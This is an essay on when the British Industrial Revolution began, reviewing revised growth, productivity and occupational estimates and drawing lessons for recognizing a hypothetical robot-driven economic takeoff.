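# Dating the start of the Industrial Revolution, and what it implies for recognizing a robot-driven growth takeoff

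## What is being dated, and why it matters for robots

The Industrial Revolution was the set of changes in technology, work and output that made Britain the world's first industrial economy between about 1760 and 1850. Few historians doubt that Britain changed greatly over this period, but they disagree about when economic growth sped up, by how much, and whether the start can be given a single date. Some researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) think that factories run by robots could one day build more such factories, and that growth would then reach rates no country has known. The dispute over dating the Industrial Revolution is relevant because governments and firms would have to recognize the start of such a takeoff from imperfect statistics.

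### What changed in Britain

Allen, in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, defines the period by its famous inventions: machines to spin and weave cotton, coal as a fuel for smelting and refining iron, and the steam engine. Two of the best-known patents date from 1769: Richard Arkwright's for the water frame, a spinning machine that a water wheel could drive, and James Watt's for the separate condenser, which greatly cut the coal a steam engine burned. Much production also moved from homes and small workshops into factories, where owners supervised workers under one roof.

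In the eighty years or so after 1780, Britain's population nearly tripled, average income more than doubled, and farming fell from just under half of national output to just under a fifth, according to Clark's *The British Industrial Revolution, 1760-1860* (2004).

Most of the early fast growth was in a few trades. Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, reprints 1985 estimates by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts. Cotton output grew 1.37% a year between 1700 and 1760 and 7.57% a year between 1760 and 1800. Over the same periods, annual growth in iron output rose from 0.60% to 4.10%. Growth in linen, an older textile, rose only from 1.25% to 1.44%, and in leather from 0.25% to 0.57%. The revolution therefore looks much more abrupt when dated by cotton than by leather.

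### The older chronology

Arnold Toynbee was the first economic historian to treat these changes as a distinct revolution. He lectured on it at Oxford in 1880–81 and began his account in 1760. T. S. Ashton's short history of 1948 fixed the span that textbooks still use, 1760 to 1830. *The Historiography of the Industrial Revolution* describes Ashton as seeing less of a discontinuity than the word "revolution" suggests, though people tend to remember him for repeating a schoolboy's summary of the older picture, that about 1760 "a wave of gadgets swept over England".

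Ashton also supplied a second date, 1782. According to Deane's *The First Industrial Revolution* (1965), Ashton found that almost every available series of industrial output turned sharply upward after that year. More than half of the eighteenth century's growth in coal shipments, and nine-tenths of its growth in cotton exports, came in its last eighteen years. The German economist Walther Hoffmann, who compiled an index of British industrial output, found nearly the same date. Annual industrial growth first passed 2% in about 1780 and stayed above that level for more than a century.

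The start of the Industrial Revolution has been dated to the 1780s partly because of what officials counted. Deane explains that the overseas trade records are the best and fullest statistics covering the whole eighteenth century, so movements in trade have largely shaped the statistical reading of the period. Trade did rise steeply in the 1780s, but this was just after the slump of 1781, which the American War had caused. A series that starts from a wartime trough will climb fast for a while regardless of the underlying trend.

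The American economist W. W. Rostow gave the most exact of the traditional dates. In *The Stages of Economic Growth*, Rostow (1959) argued that every industrializing country passes through a "take-off", about two decades in which a few leading sectors adopt modern techniques and grow rapidly. He dated Britain's take-off, led by cotton, "from, say, 1783". Earlier industrial surges had petered out, but he argued that during the take-off the economy became able to absorb a shock, move its investment elsewhere and resume growing. He allowed two decades because that resilience takes time to show. He also offered a numerical sign, net investment of at least 10% a year, though he conceded that defining the take-off this way was close to a tautology.

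The book that followed in 1960 gave the British take-off its familiar dates, 1783 to 1802. Deane notes in her second edition that by 1978 Rostow had extended the take-off to 1783–1830 and described the original two decades as only an "initial surge".

Deane and Habakkuk (1963) described it as generally agreed that the crucial transformation took well under a century. Deane and W. A. Cole had just published the first thorough attempt to measure the growth of the whole British economy over this period, which found that output began to draw decisively ahead of population after 1785 (quoted in Wrigley 2003, *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*). Later estimates, now usually called the Crafts–Harley view, put British growth from about 1760 to 1830 lower and found fast change in only a few industries. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, reports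 that recent research confirms a gradual acceleration with no take-off.

The American historian J. U. Nef was at the other extreme from Rostow. In 1934 he traced large-scale industry back to the middle of the sixteenth century. Deane thought the two differed more in emphasis and method than in substance. That seems right about Nef, because the continuity he found depends partly on what he chose to look at. But it seems too generous to Rostow, whose claim that growth jumped within twenty years is quantitative, so better data can disprove it.

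### Measuring growth

The usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all goods and services a country produces in a year. GDP per head is that value adjusted for inflation and divided by population. The inflation adjustment matters a good deal. Using estimates from the time, Deane puts average money income in England and Wales at £12 to £13 in the 1750s and about £22 at the end of the century, a rise of about three-quarters, but she warns that such sums mean little until one knows what they would buy.

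Nobody compiled GDP in the eighteenth century, so historians build output indices. An output index combines the outputs of many industries, each weighted by its importance, into a single series for total output.

A growth rate is the percentage by which something increases in a year. The doubling time is the number of years that thing takes to double, which is approximately 70 divided by the growth rate in percent. Suppose a country's output grows 2% a year and its population grows 1.3%. Output per head then grows by 1.02/1.013 − 1, or about 0.7% a year. Total output doubles in about 35 years, while output per head takes about a century. After thirty years, total output is 81% higher, but output per head is only 23% higher.

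Britain's population growth accelerated in these same decades, reaching a peak in the early nineteenth century unmatched before or since. Wrigley therefore argues that total output would have accelerated substantially unless output per head had fallen, and he treats output per head as the variable that matters. A start date based on total output may actually mark a rise in births.

Trend growth is the rate that remains after removing short-run movements, such as those caused by harvests, wars and credit crises. A trend break is a date when trend growth changes lastingly, and a growth regime is the long period between breaks, when the trend rate stays roughly the same. It is now accepted that the economy grew at times before 1750. Mokyr, following the historian E. L. Jones, says that these earlier spells of growth gave way to stagnation or retreat, while the growth that began in the Industrial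 Revolution lasted.

Growth can come from more inputs (workers, machines, land) or from getting more out of each of them. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all inputs combined. Economists cannot observe it directly, so they take the growth of output, subtract the growth of each input weighted by its share in costs, and call the remainder TFP growth. Any error in the other figures therefore ends up in it. Clark (2024), in *The Industrial Revolution*, treats TFP growth as central and finds that in England it rose from close to zero before 1800 to rates typical of a modern economy by 1860. On that measure, most of the change came well after Rostow's take-off had ended.

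Some of the gap between rapid invention and slow aggregate growth is arithmetic. In Mokyr's example, a modern sector makes up 10% of an economy and grows 4% a year, while the traditional rest grows 1%. The whole economy grows 1.3% a year at first and 1.39% after ten years. After thirty years the modern sector still accounts for only 21% of output. It takes seventy-four years to reach half, by which time total growth is 2.5%. Aggregate growth never leaps, however sudden the change inside the modern sector was. Mokyr thinks these hypothetical numbers fit the British record rather well. The slow rise depends on the modern sector growing at 4%, and one that doubled every year or two would outgrow the traditional economy far sooner.

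### Three questions that share one word

The "start" of the Industrial Revolution can mean when growth changed, when someone could first have established the change from data, or when people came to agree on it. For Britain, these dates are generations apart.

The onset of a growth regime is the date it begins, which can be defined only relative to a stated measure and rule. Hoffmann looked for industrial output growth above 2% a year, which gave him 1780. Clark's TFP figures suggest a nineteenth-century onset. Mokyr says that no test can settle which series "measures" the Industrial Revolution, since national income grew gradually while patents and cotton output grew much faster. But the choice need not be arbitrary. For someone who wants to know when ordinary people could expect to be richer than their parents, output per head is the right measure and cotton exports are misleading.

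An onset can be established from data only once the data exist and the change has lasted. Mokyr writes that nobody in 1815 could have told whether the progress of manufactures was temporary or the start of something cumulative. Earlier spells of growth had ended, which gave people at the time reason to be sceptical. They also had no index to consult, since Hoffmann computed his in the 1930s and Deane and Cole published theirs in 1962. Statisticians now work far faster, but they revise their figures for years afterwards, so it matters whether a test uses the finished series or real-time data, the figures available on a given date before later revisions.

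Historians were slow to agree on when the Industrial Revolution began, and their agreement did not last. The term "Industrial Revolution" became popular only after Toynbee's lectures were published in 1884, more than a century after 1760, his starting date. That date went unchallenged for about fifty years, until Nef attacked it. By Deane's day, the conventional date had moved to the 1780s, and later estimates undermined that date too. Some scholars have since denied that there was an industrial revolution at all.

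The recognition lag is the time between an onset and the date when informed observers can establish it, or the date when they agree on it. These two dates can be far apart, because people may accept a change before the figures support it or still dispute it long after the figures do.

### The robot hypothesis

Davidson and Hadshar describe the modern counterpart in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a "rough research note" published by Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They argue that once AI can direct machines well enough to do all physical work, robots and automated factories could make more robots and factories without human labour. No single robot would have to copy itself, because many factories would together reproduce the whole system, each making parts for the others' machines. The more machinery there was, the more it could build each year, so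 the stock would grow at a steady percentage rate, like money at compound interest. If robots also became cheaper to make as production expanded, that rate would rise. A robot-driven takeoff, in this sense, is a lasting rise in economic growth that automated factories cause by producing more robots and factories. This remains a hypothesis, as no such loop exists, and Forethought says it is less confident than usual in the note's methods and conclusions.

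A recognition lag would do more harm the faster the loop runs. The robot doubling time, D, is the time it takes the stock of robots and other automated machinery to double. If observers need L years to recognize the takeoff, the stock grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) in that time. An economy that doubles every 35 years grows by about 10% during a five-year lag, so a government that notices late has lost little. During the same lag, the robot stock more than triples if its doubling time is three years, and grows 32-fold if it is one year. Forethought's tentative guesses for the first doublings range from about a year to a few years.

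Governments' concern is partly military. If the process were fast, a country that led in AI and robotics could gain a decisive economic and military advantage, and its rivals would want to recognize the takeoff before that happened. Firms that supply power, metals or factory sites to an industry that doubles every year or two must commit money well before national accounts can confirm the trend, because a new factory alone currently takes one to two years to build. Waiting for certainty could mean missing most of the growth, but a surge in robot orders may turn out to be an ordinary investment boom, which would leave firms that expanded early with capacity they don't need.

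## How the growth estimates were revised downward

Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's 1962 figures imply that British output grew 2.7% a year between 1801 and 1831. Thirty years later, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated the rate at 1.9%. Most of the reduction came from weighting and pricing old records differently, rather than from finding new ones.

### Shares times growth

An output index weights each industry's growth by the industry's size. In any one year:

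growth of total output = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

Here g₁ is the growth rate of the first industry and s₁ is its share of total output, and so on through all n industries. The shares add up to 1. The usual measure of size is value added, which is an industry's sales minus what it pays other industries for materials. Using value added avoids counting the iron in a steam engine twice.

If a historian gives cotton ten percentage points too much weight, at the expense of everything else, the estimate of total growth changes by 0.10 × (cotton's growth − growth of the rest). With cotton growing 7% a year and the rest 1.5%, the error adds 0.55 percentage points to the estimate. The error is this large because cotton grew much faster than the rest, and the same mistake for an industry of average growth would not change the estimate.

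The evidence on each industry's share of industrial output is poor. Harley's *British Industrialization Before 1841* (1982) cites an estimate of industrial output in 1783 by David Macpherson, a writer of the time. In Macpherson's figures, cotton makes up just under 2% of the total, excluding building, food and drink, and iron makes up 23%.

### Hoffmann's missing industries

Walther Hoffmann's index, which appeared in English in 1955, showed industrial output growing about 2.5% a year between 1760 and 1800. He had no output records for many industries, so he assumed they had grown at the weighted average rate of the industries he could measure.

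Hoffmann filled the gaps by assigning the weight of the missing industries to the measured ones, which assumes that both groups grew at the same average rate. If half of industry has no records, this method doubles the weight of every measured industry. Cotton and iron should each have had a weight of about 6%, but each got about 12%. The missing industries probably grew more slowly than the measured ones, since many were small, scattered trades that used old methods. Even in the 1840s, cotton, iron and steam made up less than a quarter of British manufacturing.

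Between 1770 and 1815, cotton output rose about 23-fold and iron output about 4.5-fold, which is 7.2% and 3.4% a year. Most other industries grew by between 40% and 200% over the same 45 years, or roughly 0.75% to 2.5% a year. Suppose they averaged 1.5%. Then the two sets of weights give:

- 6% each: 0.06 × 7.2 + 0.06 × 3.4 + 0.88 × 1.5 = 1.96% a year
- 12% each: 0.12 × 7.2 + 0.12 × 3.4 + 0.76 × 1.5 = 2.41% a year

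Over 45 years, output rises 2.4-fold with the lower weights and 2.9-fold with the higher ones, even though each industry's growth is the same in both calculations. These figures treat the weights as averages for the whole period. If the weights were instead the shares in 1770, cotton's share would rise as it outgrew the other industries, and the two annual growth rates would be about 2.7% and 3.5%.

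Hoffmann knew that the choice of weights mattered. Harley found it surprising that he never tested what other weights would do.

### Deane and Cole's substitutes for output

For the eighteenth century, Deane and Cole combined five series (agriculture, export industries, home industries, rent and services, and government and defence), using weights that reflected the economy of about 1700. They had direct figures only for government spending. For the rest they used substitutes, which Harley describes in *Foundations of British Quantitative Economic History*. They used population for the main trend in agriculture and services, which together made up nearly three-quarters of the index in 1700. They used excise taxes for manufactures that did not enter foreign trade, and the sum of the official values of imports and exports for the larger group of manufactures that did.

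These choices largely determined when the index would speed up. It accelerates in the 1740s because estimated population growth accelerated then, and again in the 1780s and 1790s because foreign trade did. Deane and Cole then used the growth of population and trade to explain the growth of output, which Harley called "perilously close to circular".

Trade is a doubtful guide to manufacturing in any case. Exports could boom because a war opened markets to British merchants, or because the colonies' population grew, without any change in how British workshops made things. Deane and Cole's own industry studies should have made them doubt their national index. They had textile output rising by only a third between 1770 and 1800, while manufacturing output in the index more than doubled. Textiles included cotton, by far the fastest-growing large industry, so it is hard to see how other industries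 could have made up the difference. Harley regrets that Deane and Cole made so little attempt to reconcile the two.

For the nineteenth century, they switched methods. They estimated total money income for census years from records of occupations, wages and income tax, then divided by a price index to remove inflation. According to Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, they used the wrong price index, which made growth in the early nineteenth century look much too fast. For example, if money income rises 20% and prices fall 10%, real income rises by 1.20/0.90 − 1, or 33%. If the index wrongly shows prices falling 20%, the estimate is 50%. This error is separate from the problem with cotton's weight, and it accounts for much of the later downward revision of growth after 1800.

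### Which year's prices?

Even with perfect records of quantities, cotton's share of total output would be hard to measure, because cloth became much cheaper as output grew. An industry's share depends on prices, so the historian must choose which year's prices to use.

A hypothetical economy makes 10 bolts of cloth and 90 sacks of flour in 1770, with each bolt and each sack worth £1. By 1840 it makes 100 bolts and 180 sacks. A sack of flour still costs £1, but a bolt of cloth now costs £0.25.

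| | Output in 1770 | Output in 1840 | Increase | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 1770 prices | £100 | £280 | 2.8-fold | 1.5% |
| At 1840 prices | £92.50 | £205 | 2.2-fold | 1.1% |

Cloth is 10% of output in 1770 at early prices and less than 3% at late prices. An industry that grows quickly while its price falls therefore always counts for more at early prices. Both sets of prices give valid estimates of growth. The Fisher index takes the geometric mean of the two estimates, about 2.5-fold here, while the Divisia index updates the weights continuously. Harley points out that both indexes approximate a single consumer's welfare gain, which is a reason to prefer them to using only early or only late prices.

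Weights can also go out of date. Deane and Cole appear to have weighted their textile index by 1801 shares of value added, when cotton was still fairly expensive. By 1841, cotton seems to make up three-quarters of the index, though its true share of value added in textiles was only about 40%. The index therefore exaggerates how fast textiles grew after the Napoleonic Wars. Robots would cause the same problem if they became much cheaper as their numbers grew.

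### The estimates in order

In his 1982 paper, Harley concluded that industrial growth in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries had been about a third slower than the existing indices indicated. Crafts had independently reached a very similar result with a series built mainly from Deane and Cole's data, which he had shown to Harley. Crafts's 1985 book extended the revision to the whole economy, with new indices for agriculture, industry and services and a different price index. He published another industrial series with Stephen Leybourne and Terence Mills in 1989, and a joint restatement with Harley in 1992.

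Mokyr compares most of the industrial estimates in *Editor's Introduction*, and Antràs and Voth (2000) compare the national ones in *Productivity Growth During the English Industrial Revolution*. All rates below are percentages per year.

| Estimate | Industry, earlier period | Industry, later period | National output, earlier period | National output, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann (1955) | 2.5 (1760–1800) | 2.7 (1800–30) | – | – |
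| Deane and Cole (1962) | 1.2 (1760–1800) | 4.4 (1800–30) | 1.1 (1760–1800) | 2.7 (1801–31) |
| Harley (1982) | 1.6 (1770–1815) | 3.2 (1815–41) | 1.3 (1770–1815) | 2.2 (1815–41) |
| Crafts (1985) | 2.0 (1760–1800) | 3.0 (1800–30) | 1.0 (1760–1800) | 2.0 (1801–31) |
| Crafts, Leybourne and Mills (1989) | 1.4 (1770–1815) | – | – | – |
| Crafts and Harley (1992) | 1.5 (1770–1815) | 3.0 (1815–41) | 1.0 (1760–1801) | 1.9 (1801–31) |

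The estimates cover different periods, so comparing the rates down each column is misleading. If each rate held throughout its period, industrial growth between 1770 and 1830 would average about 2.6% a year for Hoffmann, 2.8% for Deane and Cole, 2.5% for Crafts in 1985, 2.0% for Harley and 1.9% for Crafts and Harley.

Deane and Cole's figure of 1.2% annual growth from 1760 to 1800 is hard to reconcile with Harley's reading of their index, in which manufacturing more than doubled after 1770. If both figures covered the same industries, output would have to have fallen by about a fifth in the 1760s, so they probably cover different ones. Mokyr calls the series erratic, which seems fair.

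The revisions barely changed Deane and Cole's estimate of about 1% annual national growth before 1800. Most of the cut came after 1800, where Deane and Cole's chronology had shown its clearest acceleration. Crafts and Harley still found that growth rose from 1.0% to 1.9%, but a rise of under one percentage point across two generations is hard to call a take-off. They rejected the idea that manufacturing inventions had made the whole economy leap forward within a generation, but they did not deny that there had been an industrial revolution.

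### A richer Britain to begin with

Lower estimates of growth after 1770 also imply that the British economy was already larger by then than historians had thought. The best evidence on its size comes from the mid-nineteenth century, when historians can draw on censuses and income tax records. Wrigley notes that estimates for those decades have hardly changed since Deane and Cole. Historians work backwards from them to estimate the size of the eighteenth-century economy, so a lower growth rate produces a higher starting figure.

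Output that grows 3% a year from 1770 to 1841 rises a little over eightfold, while output that grows 2% a year rises about fourfold. If both paths end at the same level in 1841, the slower one must start twice as high. The revision to industrial growth was roughly this large, which is why Harley could conclude that industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century was nearly twice what earlier historians had assumed.

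The effect on living standards is also large. The rates that Mokyr reports for income per head are:

| | 1700–1760 | 1760–1800 | 1800–1830 | 1830–1870 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deane and Cole | 0.44% | 0.52% | 1.61% | 1.98% |
| Crafts | 0.30% | 0.17% | 0.52% | 1.98% |

Deane and Cole's growth rates imply that income per head doubled between 1760 and 1830, while Crafts's imply that it rose by only a quarter. If both estimates agree on income in 1830, then income per head in 1760 was almost 60% higher on Crafts's estimate than on Deane and Cole's.

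That extra income must have come from earlier growth, including the spells before 1750, which suggests that Britain began to pull away from bare subsistence well before 1760. But the revision also moves the later speed-up in growth to a later date. On Crafts's figures, output per head grew more slowly in the forty years after 1760 than in the sixty before, and the largest jump came after 1830. Even for the supposed take-off of 1780–1801, Crafts's rate, which Wrigley quotes, is 0.35% a year, against 0.31% for 1700–60. That difference is too small to detect reliably in data this rough.

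There are two candidates for the onset, one before the traditional dates and one after. The 1780s are no longer a good candidate if the measure is output per head.

### Disputes over cotton

Several scholars objected that Crafts and Harley had only reworked Deane and Cole's data. Others, notably Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson, doubted that national aggregates could capture the change at all. The historian Julian Hoppit questioned the shares, which rest on fragile evidence about value added.

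R. V. Jackson used the same data but argued for higher weights on the faster-growing industries. His index has a trend break in industrial output as early as the 1780s, whereas the Crafts–Harley view put the acceleration in the 1810s. Yet Antràs and Voth find his index not very different overall, and Crafts and Harley accepted it as a possible reading of the evidence, though they thought any correction should be downward. The acceleration is hard to date because two indices can show nearly the same growth in output over fifty years and still place it a generation apart.

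In 1994 Javier Cuenca Esteban made a more radical challenge, using customs estimates of cotton prices to argue that prices had fallen steeply after 1770. The volume of cloth is its total value divided by its price, so a steeper fall in price means faster growth in volume. His figures raise estimated industrial growth between 1770 and 1801 from Crafts and Harley's 1.27% a year to 2.61%, faster even than Hoffmann's rate.

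Crafts and Harley replied that he had used the wrong prices, and that his figures implied a much larger cotton industry in 1770 than anyone had believed. The second point follows from the price-weight problem, because a very high price for cloth in 1770 increases both the industry's estimated growth and its starting share, and both raise the index.

Cotton prices are easy to get wrong. Harley criticizes the economic historian McCloskey for comparing a piece of cloth that sold for 70 or 80 shillings in the 1780s with one that sold for about 5 shillings in the 1850s. The earlier piece seems to have been fancy muslin and the later one plain calico. Muslin took four times as long to weave and cost roughly four times as much, so much of the apparent fall in price came from the change of product.

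Antràs and Voth report that Cuenca Esteban failed to convince most scholars, but his revision would matter if it were right. It raises GDP growth between 1760 and 1801 from 1% to about 1.4% a year. Mokyr calculates that GDP would then have risen 75% over the period instead of 49%, while population rose about 40%. Output per head would have grown by about 25% instead of 6%. Whether ordinary people could have noticed any improvement before 1800 therefore depends partly on the price of cotton cloth in 1770.

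### Temin and the soap exports

The American economic historian Peter Temin took a different approach in 1997. He asked whether the Crafts–Harley view fitted what Britain sold abroad.

McCloskey had earlier estimated that, weighted by size, the industries that modernized added 0.52 percentage points a year to national productivity growth between 1780 and 1860, and that agriculture added 0.12. Deane and Cole's output figures implied a national total of 1.19, so McCloskey credited the remaining 0.55 to all other activities. Crafts repeated the calculation with his own lower total of 0.71 but kept the figures for individual industries, so the remainder fell to 0.07. The revision implied that the makers of pottery, glass, soap and hundreds of other goods had barely improved their methods in eighty years, though nobody had studied those trades afresh.

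Temin thought trade records contradicted the view that progress was confined to a few industries. Suppose a British or a foreign worker can make either 10 yards of cloth or 5 pots in a day. Then the British invent machines that let one worker make 50 yards, while nothing else changes. Making a pot in Britain now means giving up 10 yards of cloth, but abroad it still means giving up only 2. Britain should therefore specialize in cloth and import its pots. Similarly, if only a few British industries had progressed, Britain should have imported most other manufactures.

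Britain continued to export linen, glass, beer, buttons, candles, paper and soap. Goods other than cotton, woollens and iron made up 44% of manufactured exports in the mid-1790s, fell to 28% by the mid-1810s as cotton exports surged, and recovered to 36% by the mid-1850s. Temin concluded that a wide range of industries must have been improving.

Crafts and Harley answered with a general equilibrium model, which solves for the prices and outputs at which all markets balance at once. They started from the economy of 1841 and worked back to 1770 by removing the growth in population and capital and the technical progress in cotton, other textiles, metals and agriculture. To test Temin's claim directly, they assumed no progress in the other traded manufactures.

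In the model, exports of these goods still rose 2.3-fold between 1770 and 1841, close to the actual 2.1-fold. Britain's population was growing fast and its farmland was limited, so it had to pay for more imported food. Cotton alone could not earn enough, because foreigners would buy much more cloth only at much lower prices. British goods such as pots also differed slightly from foreign ones, so buyers abroad did not switch entirely to the cheapest maker. When Crafts and Harley removed the limits on farming from the model, these exports rose only 1.2-fold.

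This shows that Temin's conclusion does not follow from the export records, but it doesn't prove that soap-making made no progress. The model also fits other trade data badly. It has metal exports rising 31-fold, when they actually rose 4.5-fold, and imports of ordinary farm produce rising twice as much as they did. The small remainder for other industries is still the difference between two uncertain estimates.

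### Checking the result with wages, rents and interest

Pol Antràs and Hans-Joachim Voth tried to avoid the output indices altogether. They relied on the fact that everything an economy produces ends up as someone's income:

Y = rK + wL + qT

Y is national output, K is capital, L is labour and T is land. The other letters are what each earns per unit after inflation: r for the rental price of capital, w for wages and q for land rents. Output can therefore grow either because there are more inputs or because each unit earns more. TFP growth, which leaves out the part due to inputs, must equal the growth of those earnings, weighted by each input's share of income:

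TFP growth = 0.35 × growth of r + 0.50 × growth of w + 0.15 × growth of q

For 1770–1801, the weighted sum is 0.35 × (−0.28) + 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.13, or 0.12% a year. Antràs and Voth compare their results with estimates calculated from Crafts and Harley's quantities, with land included as an input.

| Growth per year | Capital rental | Wages | Land rents | TFP from earnings | TFP from quantities |
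|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770–1801 | −0.28% | 0.40% | 0.13% | 0.12% | 0.19% |
| 1801–1831 | 0.83% | 0.34% | 0.20% | 0.49% | 0.50% |
| 1831–1860 | 0.74% | 0.56% | 0.11% | 0.56% | 1.0% |

The estimates agree closely before 1831, even though the wages came from a new survey of 24 occupations and industries, the rents from land that charities owned, and the interest rates from government bonds. For comparison, in 1981 the economic historian Charles Feinstein had used Deane and Cole's output figures to estimate TFP growth of 0.2% a year for 1760–1800 and 1.3% for 1801–30.

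Antràs and Voth then varied their assumptions. None of the variants they report raises TFP growth before 1801 above 0.24% a year, and several make it negative. The result for 1801–31 is less secure. When they replaced their cost-of-living index with an index of wholesale prices, TFP growth in those years rose from 0.49% to 1.66% a year, higher even than Feinstein's figure. They had good reasons to prefer the cost-of-living index, which covers more goods and includes house rents. But the same kind of choice had inflated Deane and Cole's growth rates, and estimating TFP growth from wages and rents still requires choosing a price index.

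### How far productivity growth has fallen since

Crafts recalculated the figures in 2019 with a new dataset from the Bank of England. For output it draws on a series by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues that broadly confirms the Crafts–Harley view. It also measures labour in hours worked, where Feinstein had only been able to count workers. For the first three decades of the nineteenth century, the two calculations are:

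- Feinstein (1981): 2.7 − 0.5 × 1.4 − 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.3% a year
- Crafts (2019): 1.62 − 0.4 × 1.59 − 0.6 × 1.33 = 0.19% a year

The first number in each line is output growth, and the next two terms subtract the contributions of capital and labour. Output growth fell by 40% between the two estimates, but the contributions of capital and labour hardly changed, so TFP growth fell by 85%. Because TFP growth is the remainder, it magnifies revisions to output growth in this way, which makes it a risky measure for spotting a new growth regime from early data.

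Changes of method can also move the estimates. Crafts's 1985 estimate of TFP growth for 1801–31 was 0.7% a year, and his 1992 estimate with Harley was 0.35%. Antràs and Voth trace much of that drop to the omission of land from the 1992 estimate. Land grew slowly, so omitting it put more weight on capital and labour, which grew fast, and left less growth to attribute to productivity.

The hours data are a weak point in the newest figures. Crafts calls them "not very reliable", and in an alternative series by Voth, hours rise so much between 1760 and 1800 that output per hour would have fallen. Better hours data could raise or lower the estimates again.

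The revisions also moved the sharpest rise in productivity growth about half a century later, to a time when steam engines and cotton mills were already familiar. In Feinstein's version, TFP growth rises from 0.2% to 1.3% a year at about 1801, then falls to 0.8% after 1830. In the 2019 version, it stays below 0.3% until 1830, averages 0.46% between 1830 and 1856, and reaches 1.34% only in 1856–73.

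## Start dates from jobs, patents and steam power

Crafts and Harley looked for the Industrial Revolution in national growth rates. In *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1990, published as a journal article in 1992), Berg and Hudson argued that these rates miss most of what changed, for two reasons. The estimates leave out much of the economy and are probably too low. And even if the growth rates were accurate, a historian could not tell from them whether a country had been transformed.

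### Berg and Hudson's objections

Crafts's industrial index covered only a sample of industries and left out food processing, metal wares, distilling, furniture, coachmaking, chemicals and engineering, among others. Many of these trades cost little to enter, so an industry could expand through hundreds of small firms that left few records. Crafts also had no direct evidence on transport, banking or shops, so for the years before 1801 he assumed that services grew at the same rate as population, which rules out any rise in services per head.

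Errors like these could change the growth estimates a great deal. Suppose the badly measured trades made up a third of the economy and grew one percentage point a year faster than Crafts assumed. National growth before 1801 would then be about 1.3% a year instead of 1.0%, and growth per head would be about 0.5% instead of under 0.2%. Berg and Hudson showed that the estimates could be too low, but they didn't offer a growth rate of their own.

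Berg and Hudson drew some of their best evidence from Crafts, who had examined industrial output in seven European countries and found a prolonged rise in trend growth during industrialization in only two, Britain and Hungary. Germany and Russia clearly industrialized too, but he found no such rise there. Berg and Hudson concluded that either the output series were too inaccurate for the purpose, or a change in trend growth was a poor sign of economic transformation.

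Their second argument was about who did the work, where, and how. Official statistics and even wage books largely omit women and children, whose role in manufacturing probably peaked in this period. The first spinning jennies had a horizontal wheel that suited the posture of children aged nine to twelve. Employers saved money by hiring women and children, but the men they replaced often ended up on poor relief, so the savings might not show up in national productivity.

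In the wool trade, slow national growth hid rapid growth in one region. British output of wool textiles rose 150% over the eighteenth century, or 0.9% a year, while Yorkshire's share of it rose from about 20% to about 60%. Yorkshire's output must therefore have grown about 7.5-fold, while output in the rest of the country rose by only about a quarter.

Mokyr's arithmetic requires sorting the economy into a modern sector and a traditional one, and Berg and Hudson also denied that anyone could do this. Cotton manufacturers ran steam-powered spinning mills but still employed weavers to work handlooms at home long after power looms were available. Peter Stubs of Warrington kept an inn, brewed beer and made files, which he strengthened with carbon from the dregs of his beer barrels.

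In their 1992 restatement, Crafts and Harley conceded part of the second argument. They agreed that industrial change had helped to alter social structure, family size and saving, and that British growth between 1750 and 1850 was historically unique. They still denied that national output had jumped. Antràs and Voth later checked productivity growth using wages, rents and interest rates. Their method needs no output records for small trades and still finds slow growth before 1801, which also weakens the first argument but has no bearing on the second. Dating a change in how people worked requires a measure other than output.

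### Jobs

The share of workers in farming is the simplest thing to count. Censuses give good figures from the mid-nineteenth century. For earlier periods, historians rely on tax lists, parish registers, wills and probate inventories, which list a dead person's movable goods and often give an occupation. Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen (2011) combined several such sources in *The Sectoral Distribution of the Labour Force and Labour Productivity in Britain*.

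| | Men in farming | All workers in farming |
|---|---|---|
| 1522 | 67% | 58% |
| 1700 | 44% | 38% |
| 1759 | 42% | 36% |
| 1801 | 35% | 31% |
| 1851 | 27% | 24% |

The share of all workers in farming fell by 35 percentage points between 1522 and 1851, and about 22 points of that fall came before 1759. Leigh Shaw-Taylor, who worked with Wrigley on England's occupational history, gives very similar figures for men, with 44% in farming in 1755 and 35% in 1813–20.

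Other records put the steepest part of the fall in the seventeenth century. *Structural change and economic growth in the British economy* (Wallis, Colson and Chilosi, 2018) used probate and apprenticeship records to build the first series of men's occupations in England and Wales before 1800. It found that farming's share fell rapidly in England between the early seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries, with a turning point in the middle of the seventeenth, but changed little in Wales. The two kinds of record differ somewhat on the pace of change but show a similar level of industrial employment by 1660–79, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The seventeenth century was a special time in Britain* (2018).

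The largest collection is Economies Past, a website that Shaw-Taylor's team built from more than 160 million records. The University of Cambridge's *Nation of makers* (2024) summarizes the results. Farming's share of working men fell from 64% in 1600 to 42% in 1740, and the share who made goods rose from 28% to 42% between 1600 and 1700. Shaw-Taylor concludes that Britain was industrializing more than a century before the Industrial Revolution.

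Clark disagreed in 2010, dating the move out of farming to the late eighteenth century and after. He relied heavily on an estimate that 42% of workers were in farming in 1817. Broadberry and colleagues replied that this figure covered only men and included miners, and that the correct one was 31%. They seem right about 1817, but their own dates are less secure. They accept Clark's estimate of 59% for the 1650s, which is based on wills, but their estimate of 38% for 1700 is based on the statistician Gregory King's social table for 1688. A fall of 21 points in about fifty years seems too fast, and some of it probably comes from the change of source.

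Many of the numbers also rest on assumptions. Records often call a man a "labourer" without giving his industry. Broadberry and colleagues assigned 64% of labourers to farming and 36% to industry in 1700, 1759 and 1801, a ratio they took from military surveys of three places in 1522. They also assumed that women did 30% of all work and, for the same three dates, were spread across sectors as they were in 1813–20. Their table therefore cannot show any change in women's work over the eighteenth century. Shaw-Taylor thinks the change was large, with 60–80% of adult women working in 1760 and only 43% in 1851, as textile work moved out of homes.

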